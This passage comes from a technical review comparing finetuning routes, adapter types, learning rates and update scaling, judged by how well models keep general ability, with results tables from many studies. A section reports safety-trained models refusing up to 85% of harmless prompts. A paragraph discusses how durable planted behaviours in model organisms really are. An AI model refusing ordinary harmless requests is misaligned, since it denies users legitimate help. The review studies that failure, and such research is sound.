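Morrison and colleagues also selected models by a different rule, the highest average of the percentage changes in general ability and the new skill. For science, this gave the same staged and one-run models but a different merged model, presumably with a smaller coefficient. That merged model scored 1.3% above the original model on general ability and gained 26.3% in science, whereas the first merged model scored 5.6% below the original on general ability and gained 36.9% in science.

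The next table gives the percentage changes in general ability and in the new skill under this second rule.

| New skill | Staged: general / skill | One run: general / skill | Weight-space: general / skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | −32.5 / +46.0 | +1.4 / +39.1 | +1.3 / +26.3 |
| Safety | −40.1 / +98.9 | +0.7 / +89.6 | −0.1 / +88.9 |
| Coding | −7.7 / +51.6 | +0.1 / +50.7 | +1.4 / +33.3 |

The one-run and weight-space routes preserved general ability about equally well, but the merged models gained a third less in science and coding than the one-run models. The damage from staged training varied greatly with the data. Coding examples did much less harm than science examples, lowering the AlpacaEval score only to 66.0.

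### Refusing harmless requests

The safety data consisted of about 66,000 dangerous prompts, each paired with a refusal. A model can fit such data by learning to refuse everything. To detect this, Morrison and colleagues used harmless prompts that superficially resemble harmful ones. The original model refused 0.8% of them. After safety training, the staged model refused 85.2%, the one-run model 40.4% and the merged model 7.2%. (The appendix lists 99.2 for the original model beside these figures, but that is the share of prompts it answered.)

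The merged model was also less safe, scoring 87 on safety compared with roughly 94 for the one-run model, 100 for the staged model and 50.3 for the original. Some of its advantage on harmless prompts therefore came from learning the safety behaviour less strongly. But another merged model scored 89.3 on safety and refused only 10% of harmless prompts, so merging would probably still have a large advantage if all three models had learned the behaviour equally strongly.

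Excessive refusal probably also explains much of the staged model's 40% loss of general ability. Its AlpacaEval score fell to 4.7, as you would expect from a model that refuses ordinary requests.

### Adding all three skills at once

Morrison and colleagues then added science, safety and coding together. For the weight-space route, they set each coefficient to the size of the new dataset divided by the size of the general one, a rule of thumb that requires no held-out data. This gives about 0.22 for science, 0.24 for safety and 0.57 for coding.

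| Route | General | Science | Coding | Safety | Harmless prompts refused, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 49.9 | 27.8 | 37.6 | 50.3 | 0.8 |
| Staged | 40.3 | 37.9 | 58.2 | 99.8 | 84.0 |
| One run | 50.1 | 39.2 | 57.9 | 95.0 | 62.8 |
| Weight-space | 51.1 | 26.6 | 45.3 | 84.0 | 6.8 |

The merged model had the highest general score but lost all of the science gain. To find the cause, the researchers merged the skills in pairs. Adding science alone had raised the science score to 34.8, and it stayed above 31 when they also added either safety or coding. Adding safety and coding without science lowered it to 18.8, nine points below the original model. Adding the science update to that pair raised the score by 7.8 points, about as much as it had raised the original model's. The science update therefore still worked, but the other two together had damaged the ability it built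 on. TIES and DARE did not solve the problem, giving science scores of 28.0 and 24.7.

The merged model's general score also hides some losses. The model dropped 7.0 points on Big-Bench Hard and 5.0 on GSM8K, but gained 17.6 on TruthfulQA. The average on the other four tests fell from 50.3 to 47.4 for the merged model and only to 49.7 for the one-run model, so one-run training preserved ability better on those tests.

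These experiments changed all the weights of a 2023 model, so the losses may differ in size with LoRA adapters on current models. Morrison and colleagues did not match the models on behaviour strength or report how results varied between training seeds. The ranking of staged training without replay is the most reliable part of the result, because its losses in science and safety were so large.

### Four customer-support tasks in one model

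*Can One Adapted Model Do It All?* (Laskar, Fu and TN, September 2026) compared the routes on newer models and included LoRA. The researchers work at Dialpad, which sells customer-support software, and wanted to know whether one model could handle several support tasks. They trained more than 200 versions of 13 chat models, which ranged from 0.6 billion to 32 billion weights.

The data came in two sets of four tasks. The public set, with 56,803 training examples, covered identifying a customer's intent, answering questions, summarising conversations and responding as a chatbot with tools. The private set, with 17,791 examples from real calls, covered listing follow-up tasks, classifying the outcome, summarising meetings and identifying the purpose of a call. Classification scores are the share of exactly correct labels. Written answers are scored with ROUGE-1, which measures how many words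 they share with a reference answer.

Laskar and colleagues tested training in four stages on two of the models. The table shows each model's average score across its four tasks.

| Training | Qwen3-8B, public tasks | Qwen3.5-9B, private tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.6 | 48.9 |
| A separate model for each task, full finetuning | 58.6 | 67.6 |
| One run, full finetuning | 58.1 | 69.6 |
| One run, LoRA | 58.0 | 69.8 |
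| Four stages, full finetuning | 34.4 | 57.3 |
| Four stages, LoRA | 49.1 | 64.6 |

One-run training did nearly as well as keeping four separate models, or slightly better. Staged training did much worse, and on the public tasks it left Qwen3-8B below its untrained score even with LoRA. The loss is clearest in intent classification, the first task trained. The untrained model got 89.7% right, and a model trained only on that task got 99.5%. After three more stages, accuracy was 25.9% with full finetuning and 78.6% with LoRA.

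Reversing the order shifted the loss in performance to the chatbot task. With full finetuning, intent classification, now trained last, reached 98.9%, while the chatbot task, now trained first, fell to 27.4, compared with 42.3 for a separate model. A trainer who has to work in stages can therefore protect the most important task by training it last, though the other tasks will lose some performance.

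LoRA's advantage in the staged route did not extend to one-run training. Across the 13 models, separate models trained with full finetuning beat the one-run version by an average of 1.2 points on the public tasks. One-run LoRA was usually close to one-run full finetuning, but for three of the Qwen3 models it trailed by four to five points on the private tasks.

#### What merging did

Laskar and colleagues tried two kinds of merging. Combining several separately trained models with TIES gave a lower average score than training on all the tasks together, and going from three models to four did not improve it. Averaging the weights of a single finetuned model with those of its starting model was more useful. For Qwen3.5-9B on the private tasks, an equal average raised the score on the untrained tasks by 16.3 points and the score on the trained task by 1.7, but the smallest model, with 0.6 billion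 weights, lost 9.6 points on the trained task.

One case closely resembles capability damage. After training only to output a call-outcome label, Qwen3.5-9B scored 3.6 on listing follow-up tasks, down from 49.2. Keeping 20% of the change in weights restored almost all of the lost ability, with a score of 46.7, and kept most of the new skill, with 77.8 on call outcomes compared with 84.4 for the fully trained model. Harmon and colleagues found that averaging weights this way does not always work.

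The study used no general benchmarks, so most of its figures measure interference between support tasks. Laskar and colleagues also fixed the training settings in advance instead of tuning them for each route, and a lower learning rate might have reduced the drops in score from staged training. Word overlap is also a rough measure of written answers. Qwen3-8B's question-answering score fell from 49.0 before training to 39.6 after training on that task alone, perhaps because the 200 training examples were simulated and differed in style from the expert-written test answers.

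### One run compared with merging

Other studies leave out the staged route but test merging more thoroughly. *MergeBench* (He, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses eight Llama and Gemma models with two to nine billion weights. The researchers trained separate versions of each model for instruction following, mathematics, multilingual understanding, coding and safety, merged the five versions by eight methods, and compared the results with one model trained on all five skills.

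The jointly trained models were generally better at the five skills. The best merges kept about 80% of the separate models' performance for pretrained models with two or three billion weights, and more than 90% for pretrained models with eight or nine billion weights and for chat models.

The merged models did better, however, on abilities outside the training data, which He et al. measured with MMLU and tests of reading, question answering and translation. Smaller merging coefficients preserved more of these abilities, as they did for the public adapters that Aharon et al. merged, and TIES preserved more than DARE. Smaller coefficients also weaken the new skills, so the merged models may have done better partly because they learned less.

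Merging saves little computing if the models to be merged haven't been trained yet. Training five separate models takes about as much computing as training one on all the data, and searching for good coefficients can take longer than the merge.

In *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) made the same comparison for preference training. They used DPO with full finetuning to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct more helpful, honest and harmless. They either trained once on mixed data selected in one of three ways, or trained separate models for different qualities and merged them.

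On Llama, the two approaches barely differed in their effect on general ability. MMLU stayed between 68.2% and 68.6% for every version, and GSM8K hardly changed in the mixed-data models. On Mistral, both approaches could reduce general ability. GSM8K fell from 46.2% to between 41.7% and 44.5% with mixed data, and ranged from 40.7% to 46.9% in the merged models.

Yang and colleagues' results support trying a good merging method, but not a general preference for merging. They conclude that merging is superior because the best merge beat the best data mixture on their combined measure of the three qualities. On Llama, the best merge gained 15.0% and the best mixture 10.2%. But only four of the 13 merging methods beat the best mixture on either model, and plain scaled summing gained 2.8% on Llama. Picking the best of 13 merging methods also leaves more room for luck than picking the best of three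 mixtures.

### Merging and staging with adapters

In *LoRI*, Zhang, You and colleagues (2025) tested merging and staging in separate experiments, using rank-32 adapters on Llama-3-8B. They merged four ordinary LoRA adapters, trained separately for language understanding, mathematics, coding and safety.

| Four LoRA adapters | Language | GSM8K | HumanEval | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each used alone | 87.1 | 64.4 | 34.7 | 91.6 |
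| Weighted sum of the products | 85.0 | 57.8 | 13.0 | 84.4 |
| TIES | 72.6 | 24.0 | 32.5 | 77.8 |
| DARE | 79.1 | 48.9 | 34.1 | 74.1 |

The weighted sum lost most of the coding skill. TIES and DARE preserved coding but did worse on everything else. Zhang and colleagues applied these two rules to the matrices A and B instead of their product, so cross terms may account for some of the losses.

LoRI gives each adapter a different random matrix A and never trains it. Random directions in a large space are nearly perpendicular, so the products BA are also nearly perpendicular, whatever B training produces. The weighted sum of four such adapters scored 40.5 on HumanEval, compared with 43.2 for the coding adapter alone. Combining the adapters still lowered the mathematics score from 63.2 to 55.8 and the safety score from 92.8 to 86.6, so some interference remained.

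Because no merge scored above 86.6 on safety, Zhang and colleagues also trained a safety adapter first and then continued training it on each of the other tasks. With ordinary LoRA, the adapter lost much of its safety training, especially after the language stage, which had about 170,000 examples. A version of LoRI that trains only a tenth of the numbers in B preserved safety best. Each task trains a different tenth, and the sets for two tasks overlap by only about 1%, so a later stage leaves most of the safety training unchanged. The restriction made the adapter worse at learning the later tasks. These experiments measured the trained skills, not general ability.

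### Averaging with an earlier checkpoint during training

A hybrid of the staged and weight-space routes repeatedly pulls the model back during the second stage. Kleiman, Dziugaite and colleagues (2025), in *Soup to Go*, save the model as it was before the stage, with weights W₀. At regular intervals they replace the current weights W with

βW₀ + (1 − β)W

and carry on training from there. They normally set β to ½. The method needs one extra copy of the weights but no data from the earlier stage.

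Frequent averaging resembles an older technique, which adds a penalty of (λ/2)‖W − W₀‖² to the loss. With learning rate η, one training step under that penalty gives

(1 − ηλ)W + ηλW₀ − η∇L

where L is the loss on the new data. Averaging after every step gives the same formula if β = ηλ and the learning rate is slightly higher. In practice Kleiman and colleagues average only a few times per stage, so the match is approximate.

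More frequent averaging keeps the model closer to W₀. Suppose training without averaging would move the weights a distance d, at a steady pace in one direction. Averaging once, at the end, leaves the model d/2 away. Averaging after each quarter of the stage leaves it d/8 away the first time, then 3d/16, 7d/32 and finally 15d/64, or about 0.23d. In a model with 2.8 billion weights, Kleiman and colleagues measured a distance of 91.0 without averaging, 45.5 with one average and 24.2 with four, close to the 21.3 expected from this calculation.

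The method was tested on Llama 2 7B, which was trained first on mathematics and then on law. The law column shows accuracy on a multiple-choice test about court rulings.

| Method | GSM8K, % | Law, % |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics stage only | 42 | 21 |
| Then law, with no protection | 0 | 64 |
| Then law, averaged once at the end | 0.2 | 61 |
| Then law, averaged four times | 46 | 53 |
| Then law, with 10% mathematics replay | 49 | 46 |
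| One run on both | 54 | 86 |
| Separate updates, half of each | 0 | 68 |

Averaging four times preserved mathematics almost as well as replay did. A single average at the end failed, and changing its weighting did not make it match averaging four times. With three quarters of the weight on the mathematics model, the single average scored 55% on law, about the same as the model averaged four times, but only 9.6% on GSM8K. So the timing of the averages mattered, not just the final model's distance from W₀.

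The method did lower the score on a second legal test, about unfair terms of service. The unprotected model scored 86%, while the model averaged four times scored 13%, no better than Llama 2 before any training. The zeros on GSM8K may mean that the model did not answer in the expected form, since Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 0 on the same test before training and 60% after the mathematics stage.

Repeated averaging was less impressive on other pairs of tasks. When Llama 2 learned coding and then mathematics, the model that was averaged four times scored 22% on coding and 36% on mathematics. Merging separate models gave 19% and 44%. One-run training scored only 9% on coding. All these figures measure how well a model keeps an earlier finetuned skill, so they don't show how much repeated averaging protects general ability.

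### Which route came first

The table lists the route that did best in each comparison. "Earlier abilities" means general ability where the researchers tested it, and otherwise the skills learned in earlier stages.

| Study | Conditions | Best at the new tasks | Best at keeping earlier abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morrison and colleagues | Llama 2 7B, full finetuning, one new skill; no replay in the staged route | Staged, by a small margin over one run in coding | One run and weight-space, nearly level when the coefficient is small |
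| Morrison and colleagues | The same model, three new skills | Staged for coding and safety, one run for science | Weight-space on the full average, one run without TruthfulQA |
| Laskar and colleagues | Qwen models with 8 and 9 billion weights, four support tasks | One run, about level with separate models | One run; within the staged route, LoRA |
| He and colleagues | Models with 2 to 9 billion weights, five skills, no staged route | One run | Weight-space |
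| Yang and colleagues | Two chat models, DPO with full finetuning | Weight-space, with the best merging methods only | No consistent winner |
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, rank-32 adapters, no one-run model in the main results | Separate adapters for most tasks | Staged with sparse adapters, for safety |
| Kleiman and colleagues | Llama 2 7B, mathematics then law | One run | One run, then replay and repeated averaging |

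The main disagreement is over whether one-run training or merging better preserves general ability. Replay could explain it. Morrison and colleagues trained their one-run models on 275,000 general instructions alongside the new examples, and the models kept their general scores. By contrast, He and colleagues trained their one-run models only on data for the five skills, so nothing in the training directly protected other abilities. Neither study tested this explanation by varying the amount of general data in one-run training.

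## Choosing the learning rate, adapter size and training length

Every route involves at least one training run, and the settings of that run can matter as much as the route. On one Llama model, changing the settings reduced the loss of general ability from 33 points to zero.

### Learning rate and batch size

Joshi and colleagues got that result by changing only the learning rate and the batch size, which is the number of examples in each training step. They used full finetuning and made two passes through the data. The first row of each pair below uses settings close to those in earlier research that found severe forgetting.

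| Model and new task | Learning rate | Batch size | Gain on new task | Change in other abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 5×10⁻⁵ | 128 | 9.3 | −33.0 |
| | 1×10⁻⁵ | 16 | 12.1 | +0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IFEval | 5×10⁻⁵ | 128 | 22.6 | −25.9 |
| | 5×10⁻⁶ | 32 | 18.2 | −1.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, IFEval | 1×10⁻⁴ | 128 | 26.3 | −20.8 |
| | 2×10⁻⁵ | 16 | 24.6 | −3.9 |

When MMLU was the new task, the larger model learned more with the gentler settings, and its other abilities were not damaged. When IFEval was the new task, the gentler settings reduced learning by 4.4 points but also reduced the loss of other abilities by 24.3 points.

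A lower learning rate can also protect a skill learned in an earlier stage. Joshi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on chemistry questions and then on choosing software tools. The second stage badly damaged the chemistry skill at a rate of 5×10⁻⁵. With a rate of 1×10⁻⁵ and a batch of 16 instead of 32, the model learned to use the tools and kept its chemistry skill.

Smaller batches help because they allow more steps. Two passes through the 2,674 chemistry examples take about 84 steps with a batch of 64 and 334 with a batch of 16. When the learning rate was below the level where severe damage began, the model usually learned at least as much with smaller batches, apparently without forgetting more.

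A low learning rate is not always enough to preserve general ability. On the bar exam questions, the SFT setting with the best sum of gain and retention gained 23.3 points but still lost 9.9 points of general ability.

The type of ability test also affects which rate looks safe. At the highest rate, scores fell by about 20 to 49 points on tests with written answers, but by only 3 to 8 points on multiple-choice tests. A trainer who checks rates only with multiple-choice tests could easily choose one that is too high.

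### Small learning rates and difficult tokens

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) had already found, in *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, that a smaller learning rate prevents much of the damage to general ability while teaching the new task about as well. They trained models on medical calculations and an e-commerce classification task. Their conference poster says they chose these tasks because open models do poorly on them, which gives people a reason to finetune.

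Lin and colleagues explain this by treating a language model as a data compressor. A token to which the model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits to store, so a model that has become worse at predicting general text needs more bits to store it. They derive an upper limit on this increase that is lower for smaller training steps. Difficult tokens, those the model considers unlikely, narrow the range of safe step sizes. Most tokens in their training data were easy, and the difficult ones were mainly specialist details such as clinical conversion factors. When the training answers contained only a label, with no reasoning, higher learning rates also gave a good balance.

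This analysis led to a method called Token-Adaptive Loss Reweighting (TALR), which gives each token a weight proportional to

p^(1/τ)

where τ is the median token loss in the batch. Since the loss is −ln p, the weight equals e^(−loss/τ). A token with three times the median loss therefore counts about a seventh as much as a token at the median. As the model learns, once-difficult tokens become more likely and gain weight.

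Papernotes' summary of *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* gives average scores on the medical task for models including Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-4B.

| Method | Rate 1×10⁻⁶: medical / general | Rate 5×10⁻⁶: medical / general |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 53.4 / 69.2 | 55.8 / 38.1 |
| Penalty on distance from the starting weights | 50.6 / 69.7 | 55.5 / 39.5 |
| FLOW, which gives difficult examples less weight | 46.9 / 69.2 | 55.3 / 45.0 |
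| TALR | 50.1 / 71.7 | 54.2 / 50.2 |

Lowering the learning rate preserved far more general ability than changing the method. SFT at the lower rate scored 19 points higher on general ability than TALR at the higher rate, and only 0.8 points lower on the medical task. At the lower rate, TALR scored 2.5 points higher than SFT on general ability but 3.3 points lower on the medical task. Lin and colleagues conclude that TALR gives the best balance of the methods they tried, though none removes the trade-off completely.

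For someone installing an unusual behaviour, TALR has the same drawback as GIFT, because it gives the least weight to the tokens that express the behaviour.

### Limits on lowering the rate

*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) attributes the benefit of a low rate to the model's internal features drifting less from their pretrained state. The paper also found that a model with a more sharply curved loss behaves as if the finetuning rate were higher. For example, on a bowl-shaped loss with curvature h, one step at rate η multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηh, so doubling the curvature has the same effect as doubling the rate. The best rate for one model may therefore be too high for another. The paper recommends the smallest rate that does not reduce performance on the new task.

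That rate may not be very small. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) found that the small fixed rate Lin and colleagues recommend severely reduced learning. The paper proposes lowering the rate when the loss on the current batch is high and raising it as the model fits the new data better. The disagreement may reflect different tasks, since Joshi and colleagues also found that some tasks need a higher rate than others.

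In research on model organisms, some results appear only at high learning rates, where general ability also tends to fall. For example, further training may remove a planted behaviour at a high rate but leave it largely intact at a low one, even over many more steps. Researchers who try only ordinary rates may therefore conclude that the behaviour is more durable than it is. If they use a high rate, they also need to measure general ability, because a damaged model may stop showing the behaviour for other reasons.

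### The step size of a LoRA adapter

How fast a LoRA adapter changes the model depends on both the learning rate η and the factor α/r, which scales the adapter's output. Ashkboos, Desai and Ghita (2026), in *Reasoning Supervision and Capability Retention in LoRA Domain Adaptation*, use αη/r as the effective step size. They trained rank-32 adapters on Qwen3-8B to sort 200,000 financial headlines into 35 kinds of event, with only the label as the answer. They searched over α, the learning rate and other optimiser settings in 432 runs.

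Only five settings beat the original model on every measure of the headline task and on all three general tests. Four of the five had a peak learning rate of 5×10⁻⁵, and four had α = 8. Their effective step sizes were 1.25×10⁻⁵ or 2.5×10⁻⁵. The table shows one of the five, averaged over three seeds.

| Qwen3-8B | Headlines | GPQA | IFEval | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 77.3 | 52.7 | 84.3 | 62.2 |
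| Best-calibrated adapter | 80.7 | 54.5 | 84.7 | 62.7 |

The apparent gains in general ability are probably partly luck, because the selection rule required them and GPQA scores varied by about four points between runs of the unchanged model. There is stronger evidence that the adapter learned the task without a clear loss of general ability. But Ashkboos and colleagues ran these tests with the model's reasoning mode off, so they could have missed damage to long reasoning.

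### LoRA or full finetuning

The idea that LoRA protects general ability comes in large part from a 2024 study by Biderman and colleagues. They trained Llama-2-7B on coding or mathematics, using either 1 to 16 passes over question-and-answer examples or up to 20 billion tokens of raw text. In each case they compared full finetuning with LoRA at ranks 16, 64 and 256. They measured forgetting with three multiple-choice tests of common sense and school science.

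After training on coding examples, the average on those tests was 41.4% with full finetuning and 50.9% with rank-64 LoRA. After training on mathematics, the averages were nearly equal, at 55.9% for full finetuning and 56.7% for rank-256 LoRA after 16 passes.

Biderman and colleagues then plotted learning against forgetting, and the pattern depended on the data. For mathematics examples, the curves for LoRA and full finetuning were close, with full finetuning slightly ahead. For mathematical text, the curves roughly overlapped until full finetuning learned much more without forgetting more. For coding examples, rank-256 LoRA learned about as much as full finetuning and forgot less. So the two methods often made much the same trade-off, with LoRA both learning and forgetting less.

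Full finetuning did better once Liu and colleagues compared all the learning rates they had tried, as the section on fair comparisons described. It also generally had the better trade-off curve on GPT-2, a much older and smaller model.

Three other studies from 2026 point in different directions:

- In *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026), the small language model BERT learned several classification tasks in turn. Average forgetting was 19.9% with full finetuning and 0.6% with LoRA. But LoRA's final average accuracy was lower, at 59.5% compared with 64.5%, so it also learned less.
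- *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) compares the methods when they learn equally well. On MMLU, Qwen2.5-1.5B learned 168 new answers with either method, and forgot 188 with full finetuning and 176 with LoRA. On a medical test, LoRA forgot slightly more.
- In *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (2026), a rank-8 adapter trained for nine passes lowered a reasoning model's scores on two hard coding tests substantially, and by more than full finetuning did.

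LoRA does not guarantee that a model keeps its general ability, and much of its apparent advantage comes from learning less. The best evidence for a real advantage comes from staged training, where Laskar and colleagues found that LoRA preserved earlier tasks much better and ended with a higher average. For a single run, saving memory is a better reason to choose LoRA.

### Other kinds of adapter

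*PEFT-Arena* (Huang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared LoRA with several alternatives, training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for four passes through either 50,000 mathematics examples or 23,000 medical ones. Its general score averages results on tests of instruction following, factual knowledge and reasoning.

Orthogonal finetuning (OFT) multiplies a frozen weight matrix by a trained matrix R instead of adding to it. R is orthogonal, so it can rotate or reflect vectors but not stretch them. Restricting R to small blocks along its diagonal saves memory.

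The other adapters in the table are closer to LoRA. PiSSA starts from the directions in which the original matrix stretches its inputs most, while KeepLoRA is designed to avoid changing those directions. VeRA trains only short vectors that scale fixed random matrices.

| Qwen2.5-7B, trained with | Numbers trained, millions | Mathematics | General, after mathematics | Medicine | General, after medicine |
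|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (base model) | 0 | 35.3 | 47.0 | 46.4 | 47.0 |
| Full finetuning | 7,610 | 50.6 | 34.2 | 53.6 | 34.4 |
| OFT, blocks of 32 | 17.6 | 46.9 | 44.4 | 48.6 | 42.4 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 20.2 | 42.5 | 39.2 | 47.9 | 36.1 |
| KeepLoRA, rank 8 | 20.2 | 40.5 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.1 |
| PiSSA, rank 8 | 20.2 | 44.5 | 24.8 | 26.2 | 18.1 |
| VeRA | 1.4 | 39.4 | 47.3 | 28.5 | 47.0 |

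VeRA preserved general ability best after training on mathematics, and KeepLoRA and VeRA both preserved it after training on medicine. But neither improved the medical score, and VeRA lowered it by almost 18 points. OFT had the best balance, learning more than rank-8 LoRA in both subjects and losing less general ability.

OFT did less well on Llama. Mathematics training with OFT lowered general ability by 12.3 points, compared with 16.5 for rank-8 LoRA and 6.2 for VeRA. After medical training with OFT, the model's medical score was below the original model's.

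The learning rate is a serious weakness in this comparison. Huang and colleagues trained each adapter only once, at a rate of 2×10⁻⁴. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* found that a shared rate especially disadvantages PiSSA. LoRA's effective step size was 4×10⁻⁴, 32 times as large as in most of the successful headline runs. A smaller step size might have closed much of LoRA's gap with OFT.

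The same problem affects their comparison of SFT with reinforcement learning. Full finetuning with reinforcement learning raised Qwen's mathematics score to 47.6 and its general score to 48.7. But the reinforcement learning run used a learning rate of 1×10⁻⁶, a fiftieth of the rate for SFT, which may account for part of the difference.

#### Distortion inside the model

To see what forgetting looks like inside a model, Huang and colleagues recorded its internal activity on the general tests before and after finetuning. They put the records in two matrices, X₀ and X₁, with one row per example and the average row subtracted. Their main measure, the Procrustes residual, is

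min over R of ‖X₁R − X₀‖ / ‖X₀‖

where R can be any orthogonal matrix. The measure first lines up the new activity with the old as well as a rotation or reflection can, then reports the mismatch that remains. Suppose two examples start at the points (1, 0) and (0, 1). If finetuning turns both by 90 degrees around the origin, the residual is 0, because their relation to each other is unchanged. If it moves both to the same point, the residual is 1, because the model no longer distinguishes them there.

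Across 20 finetuned models, the correlation between the residual and forgetting was 0.71. The residual, measured in one representative part of the network, averaged 0.13 for OFT, 0.18 for LoRA and 0.44 for PiSSA. Models trained with these methods lost an average of 7.8, 16.0 and 34.6 points of general ability, respectively. Full finetuning had a lower residual than LoRA, at 0.16, but a larger loss of ability, at 17.3 points, so the residual does not rank every method correctly. PiSSA's extreme values probably also strengthen the correlation, which drops to 0.57 when calculated from ranks. The residual may help researchers understand the damage, but an ability test measures it more directly.

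### Rank and layers

Raising the rank lets an adapter learn more, at least on difficult tasks. In the study by Biderman and colleagues, adapters trained for four passes through the coding examples scored 35.8% on HumanEval at rank 16, 41.7% at rank 64 and 49.8% at rank 256. Full finetuning peaked at 49.7%. Higher-rank adapters also tended to forget more.

Rank has a less regular effect on general ability over the small ranks that most people use. When Huang and colleagues trained Qwen on mathematics at ranks 4, 8, 16 and 32, its general scores were 41.7, 39.2, 34.9 and 38.2. They did only one run per rank, so some of this variation could be chance. Rank 16 or 32 is a sensible starting point for a simple behaviour, and the rank can be raised if the model cannot learn it.

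Splitting the rank between two adapters did no better than using a single adapter in the headline study. Ashkboos and colleagues added reasoning written by the larger Qwen3-32B to the training answers, then compared one rank-32 adapter with one equal and two unequal splits of that rank. In each pair, both adapters learned from the labels, but only the reasoning adapter learned from the reasoning. Training on labels alone remained better for the headline task on most measures, and general ability stayed near the original level either way.

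There is less evidence on which layers to adapt. Biderman and colleagues, who adapted all the large matrices, found that LoRA's results depend strongly on this choice. Restricting LoRA to the attention matrices does not ensure that a model forgets less. Models trained this way in *Collaborative Parameter Learning* forgot roughly as much as fully finetuned ones.

The size of an adapter's update may matter more than its rank. *Can Spectral-Clipping Enable Better Learning While Forgetting Less for Low-Rank Adaptation?* (Wi and Park, 2026) reports that LoRA's singular values, which measure how strongly the update stretches its inputs, grew during training as performance on the original task fell. Wi and Park reduced the forgetting by capping these values at a level taken from the original weights. They measured the growth in RoBERTa, a small, older model. In larger models, Joshi and colleagues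 found that neither the distance the weights had moved nor the training loss clearly separated harmful runs from harmless ones. Trainers can't yet rely on such measurements in place of ability tests.

### Number of passes and when to stop

More passes over the training data usually mean more forgetting. Biderman and colleagues saw this over 1 to 16 passes, and Sheikh found that about eight passes over the same solutions could make a skill fragile even when its score looked normal. Fresh examples are therefore better than repeated ones when available.

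Joshi and colleagues found that severe forgetting at a high learning rate began early in training, so fewer passes would not have prevented it. Longer training does not fully compensate for a low rate. On the chemistry task, a third pass at a low rate added a little learning and hardly changed retention, but the model still learned less than in two passes at a higher rate.

For most behaviours, one to three passes should be enough for a first attempt. The best stopping point is the earliest saved checkpoint that shows the behaviour strongly enough, provided its general ability is acceptable. Checkpoints for merging may need to come earlier.

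### Shrinking a finished update

A trainer can also weaken a finished update D by using W + kD instead of W + D, with k between 0 and 1.

A simple model explains why shrinking can work. Suppose the finished model is at the bottom of a bowl-shaped loss for the new task, and the starting model is at the bottom of another for general text. At scale k, the model keeps a share 1 − (1 − k)² of its gain and suffers a share k² of the damage. For an invented run that gained 20 points and lost 8, assuming that scores follow the losses, the results would be:

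| Scale k | Gain on new task | Loss of general ability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | 8.0 |
| 0.7 | 18.2 | 3.9 |
| 0.5 | 15.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.3 | 10.2 | 0.7 |

Shrinking the update by 30% removes about half of the damage to general ability and only 9% of the gain on the new task, because the new-task loss is nearly flat around the finished model. Shrinking it further loses more learning for each point of general ability saved.

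Huang and colleagues found this general pattern with full finetuning and several kinds of adapter. For OFT, adding only part of the weight change would no longer give a rotation, so they reduced the rotation itself. They build the rotation R from a matrix Q, where Q = 0 means no rotation, and replace Q with √k·Q. At k = 0.4, this leaves about 63% of a small rotation.

| OFT on Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | General, after mathematics | Medicine | General, after medicine |
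|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 35.3 | 47.0 | 46.4 | 47.0 |
| Finished adapter | 46.9 | 44.4 | 48.6 | 42.4 |
| Shrunk, k = 0.4 | 48.1 | 47.5 | 48.8 | 48.2 |

The shrunken models recovered all the lost general ability and kept all of their new skill, which is better than the simple model predicts. Some of this may be luck, since k = 0.4 was one of several scales tested. A separate scale for each layer, calculated without a search, did about as well.

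Checkpoints saved during training gave a different trade-off from scaling down the final update. A model stopped halfway through training has different weights from one with half the final update applied, so testing one doesn't replace testing the other.

Shrinking the weight change works less well after a gentle run. In Papernotes' medical results for a learning rate of 1×10⁻⁶, averaging the finetuned weights with the starting ones raised general ability from 69.2 to 72.7 but cut the medical score from 53.4 to 19.8. Averaging removed most of what the model had learned, and there was little damage to general ability for it to undo. Zhou and Rodolà found that installed behaviours can also vanish when the weight change is halved, so a trainer has to measure behaviour strength again at every scale.

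### A procedure for choosing settings

The label after each step gives the strength of the evidence that it limits damage.

1. Decide how strong the behaviour must be and how much general ability the model may lose. Choose a few ability tests, including some with long written answers. For Joshi and colleagues, MMLU, MATH and a test of refusing harmful requests led to the same settings as all nine of their ability tests. (Strong evidence for measuring both behaviour and ability, moderate for using only three tests.)
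2. Search over learning rates with a small batch, such as 16. Start in the middle of a list of rates, move down if the model loses more than the limit, and otherwise move up. With a limit of two points, this search and one check of a larger batch took Joshi and colleagues four settings instead of 21. It found the best setting on two tasks and came within 2.7 points on the third. (Strong evidence for lowering the rate, moderate for this search.)
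3. Use LoRA if memory is short, with a rank of 16 or 32 on all the large matrices, and tune αη/r rather than the learning rate alone. (Weak evidence that the rank or choice of layers protects general ability.)
4. Make one to three passes, prefer new examples to repeated ones, and save checkpoints. (Moderate evidence.)
5. If the loss is still too large, add replay before trying an unusual adapter or token weighting. (Strong evidence for replay, weak for the alternatives.)
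6. Test the finished update at several scales, such as 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, measuring both the behaviour and general ability. (Moderate evidence, because shrinking sometimes removes most of the learning.)
7. Repeat the chosen setting with new seeds and score it on fresh questions. (Strong evidence that the best of many noisy scores is too optimistic.)

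## Choosing who writes the training answers

Even with good settings, the training answers can lower a model's general ability, depending largely on who wrote them. On-model data are answers written by the model being trained, and off-model data are answers written by a different model. The model that writes the answers is the teacher, and the model that learns from them is the student. Developers often pick a strong teacher because its answers are better or because it shows a behaviour the student lacks, but a student can lose ability even when the answers it trains on are correct and well written.

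### Chat answers that harmed mathematics

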